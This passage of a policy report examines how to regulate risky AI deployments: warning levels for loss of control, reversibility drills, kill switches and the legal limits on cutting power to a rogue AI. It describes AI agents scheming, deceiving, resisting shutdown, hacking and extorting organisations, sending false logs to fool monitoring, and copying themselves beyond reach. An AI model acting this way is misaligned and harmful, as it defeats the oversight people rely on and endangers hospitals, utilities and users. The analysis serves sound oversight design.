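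Reviewing which systems a model can access does little to prevent dangerous advice, since the model can give it through text alone. Regulators also could not review every small business that connects an agent to its email. A combined rule could use capability thresholds to restrict dangerous advice and to identify the most capable models. It could then require a deployment review when a company wants to connect one of those models to a power grid, a weapon or an AI laboratory.

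### Warning levels for loss of control

Companies can review a deployment before it starts, but they also need to know when to intervene later. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapt a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. They list seven indicators, which are kinds of behaviour that could lead to a loss of control:

- **Scheming:** secretly pursuing goals that people did not intend while appearing to cooperate.
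- **Manipulation:** exploiting vulnerable users, or working with other AI systems to get around human control.
- **Deception:** systematically giving people false beliefs.
- **Self-preserving behaviour:** avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement.
- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** getting access, permissions or human help beyond what people have allowed.
- **Goal misgeneralisation:** competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation. In one experiment, an agent learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. When researchers moved the coin to the middle, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.
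- **Drift:** gradually becoming less safe during use or through updates.

An "indication" is a documented example of one of these behaviours. The warning level depends on where indications appear, how often, and whether several appear together.

| Level | What raises the risk to this level |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications anywhere |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that find the same indicator |
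| 3 | A consistent pattern across deployments, two or more indicators in one system, or behaviour that is becoming more frequent or sophisticated |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls have failed, corrections do not work, and harm is occurring on a large scale |

The scale includes a point beyond which people cannot return a system to a safe state without destructive measures. This makes the scale partly an outcome criterion, although most of its levels depend on behaviour that people can observe before a system reaches that point.

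Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level. But they report that all seven indicators have appeared in experiments, academic research and real deployments, so by their definitions the level must be at least 2.

A single case is harder to classify. Mythos 5's attack on the open-source project arguably includes deception, manipulation and unauthorised resource acquisition, plus strategic concealment, which would suggest Level 4. But it began in a test, and the UK AI Security Institute found no evidence of real-world harm. The scale's wording is also unclear about whether Level 4 requires all the listed conditions or only some.

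The scale also needs a response for each level to work as a rule. A law could require an investigation at Level 2, tighter permissions at Level 3 and a suspension at Level 4. It could require each response one level lower for models above a stated capability threshold, since a more capable system might do more damage before people could react.

Even so, a warning may come too late. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that by Level 4 the systems may already be in large-scale use, and that AI can act faster than people can respond. The level also depends on people looking for incidents and reporting them.

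### Requiring that a deployment stay reversible

A regulator could instead require companies to prove that they can undo a deployment. A company would have to specify what it could restore, how quickly and at what cost. For the grid agent, a rule might require the company to:

- start in one district and expand only after a set period without serious faults;
- be able to cancel all of the agent's access within one minute;
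- keep backups of the grid's settings where the agent cannot reach them, and restore them within an hour;
- run the grid without the agent for three days, twice a year.

Starting in one district also preserves the option value described earlier, because the company can still act on what it learns.

An inspector can check such a requirement much more easily than a prediction about a model. The inspector can arrive unannounced, tell staff to cut the agent off, and see whether they do it within a minute. By contrast, even passing thousands of tests may not rule out rare misbehaviour. A drill is also useful whether the agent fails because of a harmful goal, a software bug or a stolen password. If staff fail the drill, the company learns what to repair.

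The drills have to include an agent that does not cooperate. Staff may easily disconnect an agent that follows orders but miss a password that an uncooperative one has secretly created. Large systems are harder still to stop because they run across many computers and have no single plug to pull (Axios, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, 2026). Companies are therefore trying to combine defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop the agents and shut down the computers they need. OpenAI's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". An automatic shutdown would be fast, but a false alarm could disconnect an agent that a hospital or power company relies on, which is another reason to practise working without it.

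### Could the government cut the power?

People often suggest cutting the electricity as a last resort. In October 2026, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a paper from Brown University, concluded that American authorities could not lawfully do this fast enough. They put a power cut at the end of a series of six responses:

| Response | Who acts | Why it might fail |
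|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer or the company using the AI | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect it or cancel its credentials voluntarily | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other people's computers |
| Shut down the building | Data centre operator | The operator refuses, cannot be reached or has lost control of its own systems |
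| Force internet companies to disconnect it | Network and data centre companies | Officials miss one of many connections, or lack suitable legal powers |
| Cut off grid electricity | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the system uses computers abroad |

In the main scenario, a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model for hacking work and runs it as an agent in rented data-centre space. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and demands payments disguised as consulting fees. It also sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The model's developer cannot shut the agent down because the licence gave it no control over the finished product.

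Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut the power could fail, including difficulty finding the computers, backup power at the site, and several uncertainties about the law and the institutions that would have to act. The computers could be hard to find because running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so the agent could be in one of many small, inconspicuous buildings.

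The main obstacle is legal, according to Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026). Grid rules do not provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site because software inside it is endangering people thousands of miles away. The authorities might eventually get a court order, but by then the agent might have copied itself elsewhere.

Even with an order to cut off a data centre's electricity, backup power is a practical obstacle. Carrier Management (2025) reported that one day in the summer of 2024, a standard safety mechanism reacted to changes in voltage, and 60 data centres near Washington left the grid and switched to their own generators. The surplus of electricity forced the grid operator and the local utility to reduce the output of power stations. Cutting off a large data centre could therefore disturb the grid without stopping the AI.

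Someone might still be able to switch off a rogue AI. The paper concerns American officials who want to force a shutdown, and a cooperative company could turn off its own computers without a court order. Colgan and colleagues also accept that officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles if civilisation were at stake. But they do not consider agents that can move to other computers faster than people can detect them and issue an order, and they think a power cut would probably fail to stop such agents.

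The finding is a good reason to plan, before deployment, how a model would be shut down. A reversibility rule could forbid a developer from licensing a powerful model unless somebody kept a tested way to cut it off, and could require the data centre to agree in advance to obey an emergency order. Colgan and colleagues argue that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision. Who should decide is also unsettled. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, finds it unclear who would use the kill switches that lawmakers want, what the switches would shut off and when their use would be justified.

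### Where a reversibility requirement fails

No developer can recall published weights, so a strict reversibility requirement would ban every release of them, however harmless the model. Adding a capability threshold can solve this problem. The rule could permit an irreversible release only if tests show that the model is well below a dangerous level of ability. Developers could then publish weak models but would have to keep strong ones on computers they control. They would also need to protect those models from theft, since they couldn't recall a stolen copy either.

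Withdrawing an agent also does not undo everything it has done. If the grid agent causes a blackout and a patient dies, disconnecting it will not bring the patient back. A company can reduce this danger by delaying irreversible actions, for instance by holding every deletion for a week before making it permanent. But some decisions, such as how to respond to a failing power line, cannot wait.

Dependence on AI may grow so slowly that no single deployment looks irreversible. The grid company might pass its drill in the first year but fail in the tenth because the engineers who could run the grid by hand have retired. Regular drills would reveal this while the company could still train replacements. Drills work less well for a whole society, since a country can hardly rehearse switching off the AI in all its banks at once. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Tkeshelashvili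 describes loss of control in 2026 as a gradual erosion of human oversight, which a stop button does little to prevent.

Backups and stop buttons also do little against sabotage that nobody notices. Suppose the agent alters a safety setting in January and an engineer discovers the change in June. If the company keeps backups for only 90 days, every copy contains the altered setting. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the related point that people may not notice how powerful a system has become until it is too late. It suggests that faster shutdown mechanisms might be only "a minor palliative" if AI systems gain power very quickly.

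### Who has to prove what?

The designs place the burden of proof on different people. This matters most when there is little evidence either way, because whoever has the burden then loses the argument.

| Design | Who has to prove what | What happens if the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Derived capability threshold | The government justifies the limit on harm. The developer shows that its model is below the threshold or that its safeguards are strong enough. | Release waits if the developer must rule out the ability, but goes ahead if testers must find it |
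| Deployment review | The company using the AI justifies each kind of access | The agent does not get the access |
| Warning levels | People who want restrictions show that worrying incidents have happened | Use continues |
| Reversibility requirement | The company using the AI shows that it can stop the system and repair the damage | Deployment waits |

The wording of a capability threshold can shift the burden of proof from showing that a model is dangerous to showing that it is not. If OpenAI had waited for proof that Astra's hacking ability was Critical, instead of acting when it could not rule this out, it would have tightened its security more than three weeks later than it did.

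If companies must prove their systems are safe, some with harmless systems will be unable to do so. A village clinic that uses AI to book appointments cannot afford the same drills as a power company. A regulator could require more proof where a failure would do more damage, but it would then have to estimate that damage, at least roughly.

The developer and the company using the AI also know different things. A grid company has no good way to find out whether a model is hiding an ability, and the model's developer cannot check whether the grid company's backups work. In the Brown scenario, the developer had no control over the agent, and the firm running it had false logs. A rule that put the whole burden on either company would have required it to prove things it could not observe.
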